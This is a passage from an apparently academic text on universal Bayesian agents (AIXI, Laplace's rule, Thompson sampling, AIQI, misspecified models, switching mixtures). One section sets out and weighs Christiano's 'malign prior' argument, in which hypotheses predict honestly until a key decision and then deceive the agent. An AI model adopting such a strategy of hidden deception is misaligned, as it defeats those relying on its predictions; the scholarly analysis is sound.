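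With a fair coin the margin is zero, and the agents' guesses may never settle. Laplace's agent guesses the symbol that has appeared more often, which keeps changing. The universal agent's probability also approaches one half, but in any given round it may be on the opposite side of one half from Laplace's. A shared tie-breaking rule would not make the agents agree, because the two probabilities are rarely exactly one half. The thesis works through the extreme case, in which one agent always guesses 0 and the other always guesses 1. After 10,000 rounds their scores typically differ by about 80, although their expected scores are equal.

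## Untried actions, traps and the choice of universal prior

In the guessing game, the agent sees the next symbol whatever it guesses, but most environments reveal less. For example, a driver who always takes the motorway learns nothing about the coast road.

The convergence theorems carry over to acting agents only on-policy, meaning only for the histories that the agent's own actions produce. An environment $\nu$ and a policy $\pi$ together give a probability $\nu^\pi$ to every history of actions and percepts. Dominance still holds, since $\xi^\pi\ge w_\mu\,\mu^\pi$, so the Blackwell–Dubins theorem applies, and an agent that follows $\pi$ comes to predict its future correctly. But $\mu^\pi$ gives probability zero to every history containing an action that $\pi$ never takes, and the theorem guarantees nothing about those histories. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike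 and Hutter, 2015) points out that AIXI's estimate of the value of its own policy therefore converges to the true value, while its estimates for the actions it avoids may stay wrong forever.

### A sealed button

Suppose the guessing game has a third option, which is to press a sealed button instead of guessing. The button either gives a reward of 1 in that round and every later one, or gives no reward and ends the game. The symbols come from a fair coin, so guessing earns an average reward of 0.5 per round. A bold agent assigns probability 0.6 to the hypothesis that the button gives the reward, and a cautious agent assigns it 0.4. They agree about everything else.

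The bold agent expects pressing to earn 0.6 a round, so it presses at once. The cautious agent expects 0.4, so it keeps guessing. Both hypotheses about the button give the same probability to every sequence of symbols, so Bayesian updating never changes the cautious agent's estimate, and it never presses. The two agents make identical predictions until they choose, but afterwards their earnings differ by 0.5 a round. Which agent earns more depends on the button.

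Much of this disagreement arises because the choice is irreversible. Suppose an agent could try the button for one round and go back to guessing if it got nothing. It would lose half a point if the trial failed and gain half a point in every round if it succeeded. If $\gamma$ is the factor by which rewards shrink each round, a trial is worthwhile when the probability that the button gives a reward exceeds $(1-\gamma)/(2-\gamma)$, which is about 1 per cent for $\gamma=0.99$. Both agents would then try the button and agree from the next round on.

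An agent that gave the button a 0.5 per cent chance of producing a reward would still never try it, although the trial could do no lasting harm. A more patient agent has a lower threshold for trying it, about 0.1 per cent with a discount of 0.1 per cent a round. An agent can also keep a mistaken belief about what produces its reward if it never takes the action that would expose the mistake.

### When a Bayesian agent learns to act well

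A policy is self-optimising for a class of environments if its average reward in each one approaches, as the horizon grows, that of an agent that knew the environment from the start. Hutter proved in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* (2002) that if some policy is self-optimising for a class, then so is the policy $\pi_\xi$ that maximises expected reward under a mixture over that class.

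The proof is short. Let $\tilde\pi$ be a self-optimising policy, and let $V^*_\nu$ be the best value that any policy can achieve in $\nu$. Then

$$w_\mu\,(V^*_\mu-V^{\pi_\xi}_\mu)\;\le\;\sum_\nu w_\nu\,(V^*_\nu-V^{\pi_\xi}_\nu)\;\le\;\sum_\nu w_\nu\,(V^*_\nu-V^{\tilde\pi}_\nu).$$

The first inequality holds because no policy can beat the best value, so no term in the sum is negative. The second holds because $\pi_\xi$ has the highest weighted value of all policies, and therefore the smallest weighted shortfall. The right-hand side divided by the number of rounds goes to zero as the horizon grows, so the Bayesian agent's per-round shortfall in the true environment does too.

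Bounding the shortfall itself requires dividing by $w_\mu$. This multiplies the bound by 4 for an agent with four equally likely hypotheses, but by $2^{50}$, or about $10^{15}$, for the universal agent when the true environment has a complexity of 50 bits. The universal agent's guarantee could therefore take an extremely long time to become informative.

Hutter's main example is the class of ergodic Markov decision processes. In a Markov decision process, the next state depends only on the current state and action. The process is ergodic if some policy visits every state infinitely often, which implies that the agent can get back from anywhere. A simple policy is self-optimising for this class. It acts at random for the first $m^{2/3}$ of $m$ rounds, estimates the transition probabilities, and then acts on the estimates. With a million rounds, exploration takes 10,000 of them, or 1 per cent.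 Both the average reward lost to exploring and the remaining error shrink in proportion to $m^{-1/3}$. If the agent discounts later rewards, the theorem requires a discount under which the agent's effective horizon keeps growing, such as weights of $1/k^2$. A fixed discount rate does not meet this condition, because exploration then takes up the same share of the agent's future however old the agent is.

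The two sealed buttons form a class with no self-optimising policy. A policy that presses fails if the button ends the game, and a policy that never presses fails if the button gives a reward. The class of all computable environments contains both buttons, so it has no self-optimising policy either, and Hutter's theorem therefore does not cover AIXI.

The two agents can therefore behave differently in an ergodic environment that is realizable for both. If the rational agent's class contains only ergodic environments, and its horizon grows, it will learn to act nearly as well as possible. It in effect assumes that nothing it tries can be fatal, which is true in this environment. The universal agent may avoid an action for ever because that action is ruinous under some of its hypotheses. So even a stable environment that both agents can represent does not guarantee that they will be close in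 value, although it does guarantee that they will be close in prediction.

*Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors* (Orseau, 2010) proved that AIXI can be suboptimal, and extended the result to agents with infinite horizons and to any static prior. The relevant standard, asymptotic optimality, requires the value of the agent's policy to approach the best value still achievable from its current history. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* reports that the Bayes-optimal agent does not meet this standard in all computable environments. Leike and Hutter attribute this to discounting. The agent must start collecting rewards early, while it still relies heavily on its prior, and it then explores too little to lose the prior's bias. The agent that gave the reversible button a 0.5 per cent chance likewise explores too little. If the button is in fact rewarding,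 the agent's shortfall is 0.5 a round and never shrinks.

### The dogmatic prior

Leike and Hutter show how bad the bias can be. Take any computable policy $\pi$ as the doctrine, and any universal mixture $\xi$. Construct an environment $\nu$ that behaves exactly as $\xi$ predicts for as long as the agent follows the doctrine, and that gives a reward of 0 for ever once the agent deviates. A program can approximate $\nu$ from below, because it can do so for $\xi$ and can compute $\pi$, so $\nu$ is already one of the universal agent's hypotheses. Now give it a large weight:

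$$\xi'=\tfrac12\,\nu+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi .$$

This is still a universal mixture, since every computable environment keeps some positive weight.

While the agent follows the doctrine, $\nu$ and $\xi$ make the same predictions, so their weights stay at $1/(1+\varepsilon)$ and $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$ whatever it observes. With rewards between 0 and 1, a deviation earns nothing under $\nu$ and at most 1 under $\xi$, so it is worth at most $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$. Following the doctrine is worth whatever $\xi$ predicts for it. The agent therefore obeys as long as it expects the doctrine to yield more than $\varepsilon$.

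Suppose that in the guessing game the symbols alternate between 0 and 1, the doctrine is "always guess 0", and $\varepsilon$ is 0.01. The agent soon predicts the alternation almost perfectly. It still guesses 0 every time, even when it is nearly certain the next symbol is 1, because following the doctrine earns 0.5 a round and it thinks a different guess is worth less than 0.01. An agent that knew only alternating sequences, and knew that guesses do not affect them, would get every symbol right.

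A second construction makes every policy optimal for an agent that cares only about its first $m$ rounds. Leike and Hutter build a universal machine on which every program must begin with a string of $m$ bits that scrambles the agent's first $m$ actions. All such strings are equally likely, so the agent expects the same percepts whatever it does. This machine is artificial, and it works only if the agent's lifetime is fixed beforehand.

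Leike and Hutter prove that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments, so Pareto optimality can't serve as a prior-independent standard for judging these agents. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Hutter's 2002 paper had shown that the Bayesian policy has this property. Suppose $\tilde\pi$ were an improvement on a policy $\pi$. The two policies must choose different actions after some history $h'$. Consider the environment that reproduces $h'$, then gives reward 1 forever if the agent takes $\pi$'s action and 0 forever if it does not. In that environment $\pi$ does better, so $\tilde\pi$ is not an improvement. The environment is computable even if $\pi$ isn't, because its program only has to store one finite history and one action.

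### Why no invariance theorem helps

Changing the universal machine shifts Kolmogorov complexities, and with them a predictor's error bounds, by at most a constant, which the data eventually outweigh. But an agent's weights determine its actions, and its actions determine what it observes, so a small difference in the initial weights can keep it from ever seeing the evidence that would correct it. In the game with the sealed button, the cautious agent gives odds of 2 to 3 that the button pays. If the universal machine made the program for "pays" one bit shorter relative to the program for "ends the game", those odds would double to 4 to 3 and the agent would press the button.

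Nobody has proved an invariance theorem for AIXI, and Leike and Hutter conclude from the dogmatic prior that there can't be one. The machines involved need not be far apart by the usual measure, which is how many extra bits one machine needs to run the other's programs. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, the dogmatic machine can run any program written for the ordinary machine with 7 extra bits. In the other direction, the number of extra bits grows with the complexity of the doctrine, so requiring short translations both ways would exclude elaborate doctrines but do much less to exclude simple ones. It would also leave open which machine to measure from. Leike and Hutter recount that Markus Müller tried to find a natural machine by weighting machines according to how briefly they can simulate one another, but the stationary distribution he sought does not exist.

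There is therefore a family of universal agents, one for each universal machine, and its members can behave very differently. The claim that a rational agent approximates "the" universal agent has almost no content unless the machine is specified. Leike and Hutter prove that for any computable policy and any margin, some universal mixture yields an AIXI whose value is within that margin of the policy's value in every environment. A rational agent that a computer can run has a computable policy, so it closely approximates some member of the family whatever it does.

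### Adding exploration

The standard remedy is to make the agent explore more than its prior recommends. BayesExp, which Tor Lattimore defined in 2013, adds phases in which the agent maximises expected information gain. Its shortfall from the optimal value, averaged over time, tends to zero in every computable environment, whichever universal machine defines the prior.

Thompson sampling is simpler. The agent draws one environment at random according to its current weights, acts as if it were the true one for about one effective horizon, and then draws again. The agent therefore keeps trying the best policy for any hypothesis that retains a fixed share of the weight, which tests predictions that an ordinary Bayesian agent would leave untested. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016) proved in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* that the expected shortfall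 tends to zero in any countable class that contains the true environment. The agent may keep making serious mistakes forever, but they become less probable over time.

Exploration can sacrifice a lot of reward even without traps. In an example from Leike and colleagues, the agent knows one slot machine that pays almost 1 every time, and one of $n$ others pays exactly 1 while the rest pay nothing. A Bayesian agent stays with the machine it knows. Thompson sampling tries about half of the others before it finds the best. With 100 unknown machines, a known payoff of 0.999 and 100 rounds to play, the Bayesian agent loses 0.1 in total and Thompson sampling loses about 50.

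A bound on regret needs a further assumption, which Leike and colleagues call recoverability. An environment is recoverable if an agent that has followed the worst policy until now and then switches to the best can still achieve almost as much from then on as one that has played optimally all along, with the difference tending to zero over time. Given recoverability and some conditions on the discount, the average regret of Thompson sampling per round also tends to zero. Under these conditions, two Thompson sampling agents with different priors will end up with nearly the same average reward, even if the priors are based on different universal machines, provided the true environment is in both agents' classes.

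*A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) presents AIQI, the most recent agent in this line, as the first universal agent without a model of its environment. For each action, AIQI predicts the total discounted reward it will receive over the next $H$ rounds if it takes that action and then behaves as usual. It predicts this with a Bayesian mixture of predictors trained on the rewards that followed its earlier actions. It then takes the action with the highest prediction, but with a small probability $\tau$ it picks an action at random instead.

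Kim and Lee prove that for any $\varepsilon>0$ one can set AIQI's parameters so that, with probability one, its shortfall is eventually at most $\varepsilon$. Lattimore and Hutter showed in 2011 that no deterministic policy can achieve this for $\varepsilon$ below 1/4, so AIQI's random choices are essential. AIQI also comes within $\varepsilon$ of AIXI in the quantity AIXI maximises, which is expected reward under the mixture from the current history onwards. An agent can therefore approximate the universal agent in value without containing any hypotheses about environments.

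The theorem assumes a grain of truth, meaning that the class of predictors contains the true distribution of AIQI's future rewards. Those rewards depend on what AIQI will do, which depends on its predictors, so the assumption is circular and not easy to satisfy. Kim and Lee satisfy it with a known construction that uses reflective oracles, hypothetical devices that answer questions about programs, including programs that consult the device. The guarantee also holds only on-policy, when AIQI learns from its own actions. If AIQI learns from a record of somebody else's actions, it learns what those actions were worth to an agent that went on behaving like that person, and it may fail to find the best policy in cases where AIXI would succeed.

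All of these agents are dangerous in environments with traps. With rewards discounted by 1 per cent a round and $\varepsilon=0.1$, Kim and Lee's theorem requires $\tau$ to be at most 1 in 10,000. AIQI has three options in the game with the sealed button, so at that maximum it presses the button at random about once in 30,000 rounds, however low its prediction for the button is. If the button ends the game, the best achievable value from then on is zero. The agent's shortfall is therefore also zero, and the theorem still holds even though the agent can earn no more reward.

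Leike and colleagues make the same criticism of their own result. An asymptotically optimal agent has no incentive to avoid traps, and must even explore them in case one contains something valuable. BayesExp must sometimes take actions that it considers very likely to lose it a great deal of reward. In some other designs, the agent hands unfamiliar decisions to a mentor. An agent on its own has no general solution, because every policy for a sealed button is wrong in one of the two cases. The cautious agent's refusal to press is a reasonable response to its beliefs, and it could not have worked out what the button does by reasoning better.

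### Could the universal prior be malign?

The dogmatic prior requires somebody to choose a strange machine. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has argued that something similar could arise with an ordinary one. The essay *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* sets out his argument, which has five premises.

1. Solomonoff's prior penalises the length of a program but not its running time. A short program that simulates a whole universe for billions of years can therefore have more weight than a longer one that models a single room.
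2. Some of these short programs simulate universes in which intelligent beings evolve. The essay guesses that 10 to 1,000 bytes would be enough to specify one.
3. Some of these beings work out that agents elsewhere use Solomonoff's prior, and want to influence them. They gain control of the part of their universe that the program reads off as its prediction.
4. They predict accurately for as long as accuracy preserves their program's weight, and give a false prediction when an agent faces a decision they care about.
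5. At that moment their program has at least comparable weight to the programs that would go on predicting honestly.

If all five hold, beings with their own goals control a substantial part of the universal agent's probabilities at the decisions that matter most.

The fourth premise does not require the switch from accurate to false predictions to be written into the program, so the program need not be longer than one that never switches. The switch follows from the plans of the simulated beings, which the program does not have to state, just as a short description of physics does not state anyone's plans. The error bounds do not exclude such a program either, because they limit only the total loss over all time, and a few mistakes at carefully chosen moments fit within that limit. False predictions about actions the agent doesn't take add nothing to the loss. The agent may therefore never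 test a hypothesis that predicts disaster unless the agent does as the simulated beings want, as with the environment $\nu$ in the dogmatic prior.

The fifth premise is the hardest to assess. Wyeth, in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, calls the universe of the agent that uses the prior Predictoria and the universe of the interfering beings Adversaria. An honest hypothesis has to specify the physics and starting conditions of Predictoria and where in it the agent's observations come from, while the hostile hypothesis has to specify the physics and starting conditions of Adversaria and then the simulation. Wei Dai, whose calculation Wyeth quotes, supposes that the physics is the same in both and that Adversaria runs a trillion simulations, each with roughly the weight of the real Predictoria. Together, the simulations would then far outweigh the real Predictoria.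 Wyeth denies that running a trillion simulations multiplies their total weight by a trillion, because picking out one copy among a trillion takes about 40 bits, which would cancel the gain in numbers.

Wyeth used to reject the whole argument because he thought that if the universal prior gives serious weight to being in a simulation, then so should we, and there is no attack. He changed his mind because of how the prior treats the agent's place in the world. We know that anything that makes predictions about our universe is part of it, and probably sits on an inhabited planet. Solomonoff's prior does not include this knowledge, so observations from inside a star or from a random cloud of dust count as serious alternatives. An honest hypothesis needs extra bits to rule these out. The hostile hypothesis already contains most of that information, since the beings in Adversaria would only bother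 to simulate places where somebody makes decisions. The prior therefore favours the hostile hypothesis for a reason that we would not accept.

Wyeth still has many reservations. Adversaria must be simple and evolve intelligent life without having it written into the program, since otherwise a program that pointed directly to the predictor in Predictoria would be shorter. The life must appear fairly early, because specifying a late moment can take many bits. Its civilisation needs vast computing power and a strong wish to influence other possible universes, a wish he suspects is a philosophical mistake. It may also have to coordinate with rivals in other simple universes. Predictoria must be computable and preferably simple, and its inhabitants must be able to reason about Adversaria.

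The attack also becomes harder over time, because moments that are easy to single out become rarer. An agent that passes many such moments without interference should learn that it is not in that kind of simulation, although this could take many years. Wyeth guesses that the universal prior is probably not malign in practice, but he can find no outright logical error in the argument.

Vanessa Kosoy, in a review posted under *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, thinks the danger is more general. She argues that it requires only that an agent prefer simple explanations, state its hypotheses directly in terms of its own actions and observations, and reason well enough to work out what beings in other universes would want. A rational agent whose hypotheses describe only coins is immune, because none of them includes such beings. It could make the same choices as a universal agent for years, then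 choose differently, and more safely, at one important decision. Kosoy would not rely on that protection, since it lasts only as long as the agent's hypotheses and reasoning stay limited.

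## Patterns and changes the rational agent's models leave out

A class that contains only coins excludes hypotheses about simulated beings, but it also excludes ordinary patterns such as strict alternation. An environment that follows such a pattern is realizable for the universal agent but not for the rational agent, whose model statisticians would call misspecified. The rational agent's prior weight $w_\mu$ on that environment is zero, so the regret bound $\log_2(1/w_\mu)$ is infinite and gives no guarantee.

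### The nearest wrong hypothesis

Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, worked out what a Bayesian comes to believe when every available hypothesis is false. If the symbols are independent draws from a distribution $\mu$, then under certain regularity conditions the agent's posterior weight concentrates on the hypotheses $\nu$ with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence $D(\mu\,\|\,\nu)$.

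Two hypotheses $\nu$ and $\nu'$ are enough to show why. Each new symbol $x$ multiplies the odds of $\nu$ against $\nu'$ by $\nu(x)/\nu'(x)$. By the law of large numbers, the average logarithm of this factor approaches $D(\mu\,\|\,\nu')-D(\mu\,\|\,\nu)$. If $\nu$ is nearer to $\mu$, this limit is positive and the odds in favour of $\nu$ grow exponentially, even though $\nu$ is false.

According to *Performance Bounds for Parameter Estimation under Misspecified Models* (2017), many well-behaved families have a single hypothesis nearest the truth. If there are several, Berk showed that the agent may never settle on one. Suppose the source is a fair coin and the agent considers only coins that show 1 with probability 0.3 or 0.7, which are equally far from the truth. Each 1 multiplies the odds for 0.7 by 7/3, and each 0 divides them by 7/3. After 10,000 tosses the numbers of 1s and 0s typically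 differ by about 80, so the odds for one of the hypotheses are around $(7/3)^{80}$, or more than $10^{29}$ to 1. The agent is then almost certain of a false hypothesis, and it will become just as certain of the other once the opposite count is ahead by a similar margin.

The nearest hypothesis can also lead the agent to the wrong action. Suppose the coin shows 1 with probability 0.55, and the agent's only hypotheses are 0.45 and 0.9. Their relative entropies from the truth are about 0.02 and 0.41, so the agent becomes convinced of 0.45. It therefore guesses 0 and is right 45 per cent of the time. An agent that believed 0.9 would guess 1 and be right 55 per cent of the time. This happens because relative entropy measures how far a hypothesis's probabilities are from the true ones, while the best guess depends only on whether the probability of 1 is above one half.

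For some tasks, the nearest hypothesis is the best one in the class. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, give the example of predicting a number with small squared error using linear models with normally distributed noise. They show that a Bayesian may fail to reach the nearest hypothesis even in this case.

In their simplest experiment, a fair coin flip determines how each data point is generated. On heads, the input is a random number between −1 and 1 and the output is noise around zero. On tails, both are exactly zero. The agent considers polynomials of every degree up to 50, all of which assume the same amount of noise at every input. The best hypothesis in the class is a flat line at zero, which has the correct average output everywhere. With 100 data points, the Bayesian agent fits a wavy curve and predicts badly. When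 the number of terms has no limit, the agent shifts its weight to ever more complex models as the data accumulate.

The points at exactly zero cause the trouble, although they lie on the right line. None of the agent's hypotheses has noise that vanishes at one input, but a mixture of many complex curves can approximate this, and it gets a better log loss than any single hypothesis in the class. Bayes' rule favours low log loss, so the agent keeps the complex curves even though they increase its squared error. Grünwald and van Ommen fix this by raising each likelihood to a power below 1, about 0.4 in this example, which makes the agent learn more slowly. They leave open how often the problem occurs in real data.

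Their evidence is experimental, though Grünwald and Langford had earlier proved a similar failure in a more artificial setting. It doesn't contradict the concentration theorems, which need further assumptions when the model is wrong, as Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin (2013) also stress in *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models*. The universal agent avoids this particular failure. If the data are recorded to a fixed precision and the noise level is computable, a program can toss the coin and generate the points, so the true source is one of the agent's hypotheses.

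### An alternating sequence

Suppose the source in the guessing game produces 010101… forever. After an even number of symbols, Laplace's agent has seen equally many zeros and ones, so it gives each a probability of 1/2. After an odd number, it has seen one more 0 than 1, so it guesses 0, but the next symbol is 1.

The agent is wrong in every even-numbered round. In odd-numbered rounds, it is always right if it breaks ties in favour of 0 and always wrong if it breaks them in favour of 1. It is therefore right at most half the time, however long it runs, and it may never be right.

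More data make it surer of its mistake. A coin hypothesis's log loss depends only on how many zeros and ones have appeared, so the nearest coin is the fair one. After 1,000 symbols, the agent gives a probability of about 95 per cent to a bias between 0.47 and 0.53. Its total log loss is

$$\log_2\frac{1001!}{500!\,500!}\approx 1{,}005\text{ bits},$$

and it goes on losing about one bit per symbol. The universal agent's total loss never exceeds the length of the shortest program for the alternation, and it makes at most that many wrong guesses. After that its earnings are 1 a round, while the rational agent's are at most 0.5.

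The agent cannot notice this. Every coin in its class gives the alternating sequence the same probability as any other sequence with 500 zeros and 500 ones, so the order of the symbols is not evidence for or against any of the coins. If the agent breaks ties in favour of 0, it also earns what it would expect to earn from a fair coin. A person would spot the pattern within ten symbols, but only because they have a hypothesis about alternation.

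### A thousand ones, then zeros

Now suppose that the source produces 1,000 ones and then zeros for ever. After the ones and $j$ zeros, Laplace's rule gives a further 0 the probability

$$\frac{j+1}{1002+j}.$$

The first 0 had a probability of 1/1002, so it costs the agent about 10 bits. The second had a probability of 2/1003 and costs about 9 bits. The tenth still costs nearly 7. The agent reaches even odds only after 1,000 zeros, and until then it guesses 1 every time and is wrong every time. Its loss over those 1,000 zeros is

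$$-\log_2\prod_{j=0}^{999}\frac{j+1}{1002+j}=\log_2\frac{2001!}{1000!\,1001!}\approx 1{,}995\text{ bits}.$$

An agent that had learned nothing and gave each symbol a probability of 1/2 would have lost 1,000. If the run of ones had lasted a million rounds, Laplace's agent would have needed a million zeros to get back to even odds.

Compare an agent whose hypotheses are "$t$ ones, then zeros for ever", for $t=1,2,3,\dots$, with weights $1/(t(t+1))$. These weights add up to 1, since $1/(t(t+1))=1/t-1/(t+1)$ and all but the first term cancel. The hypotheses that allow $n$ ones are those with $t\ge n$, and by the same cancellation their total weight is $1/n$. The agent has therefore lost $\log_2 1000$, or about 10 bits, by the end of the ones. At the first 0, only the hypothesis $t=1000$ survives. The probability of that 0 was

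$$\frac{1/(1000\cdot1001)}{1/1000}=\frac{1}{1001},$$

which costs another 10 bits. The agent then predicts every later symbol with certainty, so its loss on the whole infinite sequence is $\log_2(1000\cdot 1001)$, or about 20 bits.

The two agents lose almost exactly the same amount on the ones, and the first 0 surprises them equally. The difference of nearly 2,000 bits arises entirely afterwards, because Laplace's agent treats the 0 as one unusual toss of a coin that has come up 1 a thousand times, whereas the other agent has a hypothesis that the pattern changes from then on.

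This agent has an advantage because it already knows what follows the break. An agent without that knowledge could restart Laplace's rule at the unknown time $t$, with the same weights on $t$. By dominance, it loses at most 40 bits on 1,000 ones followed by 1,000 zeros: 20 for the time of the break and 10 for each half. The plain rule loses 2,005 bits on the same sequence.

### What the universal agent does at the first zero

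The universal agent has all of these hypotheses, since a short program can print 1,000 ones and then zeros. If that program is 40 bits long, the agent makes at most 40 wrong guesses on the whole sequence.

The universal agent doesn't foresee the first 0. After $n$ ones, it gives a 0 a probability of about $2^{-K(n)}$. For most $n$ near 1,000, this is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000, up to a constant factor that depends on the machine. The probability is a little higher when $n$ is easy to describe, as 1,000 is. Hutter admits that this looks odd, but points out that some things do happen on special dates. For example, programmers expected software to fail on 1 January 2000.

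These probabilities shrink, but not quickly at every step. Hutter (2009) reports in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* that the probability the universal predictor gives to a wrong symbol at time $t$ is at least about $2^{-K(t)}$, even when the sequence is perfectly regular. This bound goes to zero more slowly than any computable series with a finite sum. The easy proof relies on the fact that a semimeasure's probabilities can sum to less than one, but Hutter conjectures that the result would still hold if they were rescaled to sum to one.

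The universal agent can recover after the break because it keeps hypotheses that philosophers usually regard as a nuisance. In Hutter's version of Nelson Goodman's "grue" problem, one hypothesis is that all emeralds are green, and the other is that emeralds found until 2020 are green and later ones are blue. Until 2020 the evidence supports both equally. The universal agent typically gives the second less weight because the program for it has to contain the date, although a machine with "grue" built into its language could reverse this. The agent still never discards the second hypothesis before the date. "A thousand ones, then zeros" is the same kind of hypothesis. An agent that had ruled out all such hypotheses as absurd would be in the same position as Laplace's agent when one of them came true.

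So universality helps an agent recover from surprises more than anticipate them, and recovery matters only if the agent survives the first one. Suppose the agent can gain an extra half point each round by agreeing that a 0 will end the game, and the rest of the game is worth 10,000 points. Accepting is worthwhile if the probability of a 0 is below about 1 in 20,000. After 1,000 ones, Laplace's agent estimates that probability at 1 in 1,002 and declines. If the universal agent's estimate is near the lower end of its range, it accepts, and the next 0 ends its game before it can use what it learns from that 0. If the ones continue for ever, accepting is right and Laplace's agent is too cautious, but an agent that is better at recognising regularities can also be more exposed when one of them breaks.

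### Enlarging the class

The rational agent's designers could have given it more hypotheses. They could cover alternation, or a source that changes once, without including every computable environment. Adding hypotheses also does little harm to prediction. If the designers move half the prior to new hypotheses and leave the other half on the old ones, the agent's loss rises by at most one bit in an environment that the old ones predicted well.

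Van Erven, Grünwald and de Rooij (2008) develop the general version of this idea in *Catching Up Faster by Switching Sooner*. Their agent has a list of predictors and a prior over schedules, each of which specifies the first predictor to use, when to switch and which predictor to switch to. They suggest the weights $1/(t(t+1))$ for the switching times. These fall slowly enough that the penalty for a late switch stays small, at about $2\log_2 t$ bits.

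Switching between models can help even when the source doesn't change. Van Erven and colleagues used two models to predict *The Picture of Dorian Gray* one character at a time, one using only the previous character and the other the previous two. The simpler model was better for about the first 100,000 characters, because it had fewer probabilities to learn, and it built up a lead of about 40,000 bits. After that the other model was better, but an ordinary Bayesian mixture, which assumes that one model is best throughout, kept following the simpler one until the other had made up the deficit, at around 310,000 characters. By then the mixture had lost about 40,000 bits that an early switch would have saved. The switching mixture changed over almost at once.

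In stable periods, a switching mixture predicts almost as well as the ordinary mixture. If its prior gives probability 1/2 to "no switch ever", it loses at most one bit more on any sequence, however long. Computing it takes time proportional to the number of predictors times the number of rounds.

*Tracking the Best Expert* (Herbster and Warmuth, 1998) introduced an older method, the fixed-share algorithm. The agent keeps one weight for each predictor and updates the weights by Bayes' rule. After each round, it takes a fixed fraction $\alpha$ of each predictor's weight and divides it equally among the others. This prevents any predictor's weight from becoming so small that it takes a thousand rounds to recover. Under log loss, the method is equivalent to a Bayesian mixture over all sequences of predictors, with a prior under which the predictor changes with probability $\alpha$ after each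 round.

With two predictors, "always 1" and "always 0", and $\alpha=0.001$, the agent gives the next 1 a probability of 0.999 during a run of ones. When the source switches to zeros, the agent's log loss on the first 0 is about 10 bits, and it then gives the next 0 a probability of 0.999. It makes one wrong guess, compared with 1,000 for an agent using Laplace's rule.

In a stable period, each round adds $-\log_2 0.999$, or about 0.0014 bits, to the agent's log loss. This adds up to about 1.4 bits in a thousand rounds and more than 1,400 in a million. The agent also never becomes confident about long runs. After a million ones, it still gives another thousand ones a probability of only $0.999^{1000}$, or about 0.37, because it always expects a change eventually.

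Bousquet's *A Note on Parameter Tuning for On-Line Shifting Algorithms* shows that the agent can learn $\alpha$ if its designers don't know which value to choose, and that the extra loss is the same as for learning the bias of a coin. In the guessing game, the agent does this by applying Laplace's rule to the changes between neighbouring symbols instead of to the symbols themselves. The table gives the total log loss in bits for the agents so far.

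| Agent | 1,000 ones, then 1,000 zeros | A million ones | 1,000 symbols of 0101… | 1,000 symbols of 0011… |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace's rule | 2,005 | 20 | 1,005 | 1,005 |
| One switch from ones to zeros | 20 | 20 | infinite | infinite |
| Fixed share, $\alpha=0.001$ | 14 | 1,444 | 9,957 | 4,975 |
| Fixed share, learned $\alpha$ | 23 | 21 | 11 | 1,005 |

Fixed share with $\alpha=0.001$ loses about 10 bits per round on the alternating sequence, because it expects the current symbol to continue. An agent that learns $\alpha$ discovers that the source changes every round, so it handles both examples on which Laplace's rule failed. But on 00110011… the source changes every second round, and the agent concludes that changes occur at random half the time. It misses the pattern of changes just as Laplace's agent missed the pattern of symbols, and it also loses 1,005 bits.

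A designer who thought of it could add a hypothesis for 0011… too, but there would always be another pattern to add. Sterkenburg presents an argument for this from the philosopher Hilary Putnam. Given any computable predictor, a program can calculate the predictor's probabilities in each round and output a symbol to which the predictor gives at most 1/2. The resulting sequence is computable, yet the predictor loses at least one bit on every symbol. Applied to Laplace's rule, with ties going to 0, this method produces 0101…. Applied to fixed share with a learned $\alpha$, with ties going to a repeat of the last symbol, it produces 0011….

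Some omissions do less harm. Suppose a source switches between ones and zeros exactly every 100 rounds. Fixed share with a learned $\alpha$ never learns the schedule. Its loss is about 8 bits per block of 100 rounds, or about 80,000 bits in a million rounds, while the universal agent's total loss stays below a constant. But fixed share makes only about one wrong guess per block, so it earns about 0.99 a round, while the universal agent earns nearly 1. Whether the gap in prediction matters depends on the stakes when the source switches.

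A change is more serious when none of the predictors describes the new law. If 1,000 ones are followed by 0011…, fixed share can quickly shift weight away from "always 1", but none of the other predictors fits the new pattern well. Herbster and Warmuth's guarantee is relative to the best way of dividing the sequence into segments and assigning one of the available predictors to each, and even that may predict badly.

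The universal agent never does much worse than any of these methods, since each one is a computable mixture and so is one of its hypotheses. It is exempt from Putnam's argument only because no program can compute its predictions. Designers can enlarge the class to cover any change they think of in advance, which often takes a few dozen bits. However, every predictor they can run will still fail on some computable sequence.

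## Possibilities that no hypothesis covers

Designers can add hypotheses only for possibilities they have thought of. Leonard Savage confined his theory of expected utility to small worlds, where a decision-maker can work out in advance what she would believe after every piece of information that might reach her. In a large world she cannot plan for every possibility in advance and has to deal with some as they arise, and Savage thought it "utterly ridiculous" to apply his theory there. Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, complains that modern Bayesians apply it everywhere.

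### Small worlds and large ones

Binmore reconstructs how Savage thought a person, here called Alice, should arrive at a prior. Alice starts with her gut feelings about what she would believe after each course of events she might live through. These judgements will probably contradict one another, so she revises them until they are consistent, giving way where she is less confident. Bayes' rule can then recover them all from a single prior. In this account, Alice does the real thinking before any data arrive, and the rule is just a bookkeeping device that saves her from remembering all her conclusions.

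This quickly becomes impractical. In the guessing game, Alice would have to consider about a million histories to prepare for the twentieth round alone. In science she could not even list the possibilities. Binmore remarks that nobody would say Newton should have considered that speeds close to that of light do not simply add up.

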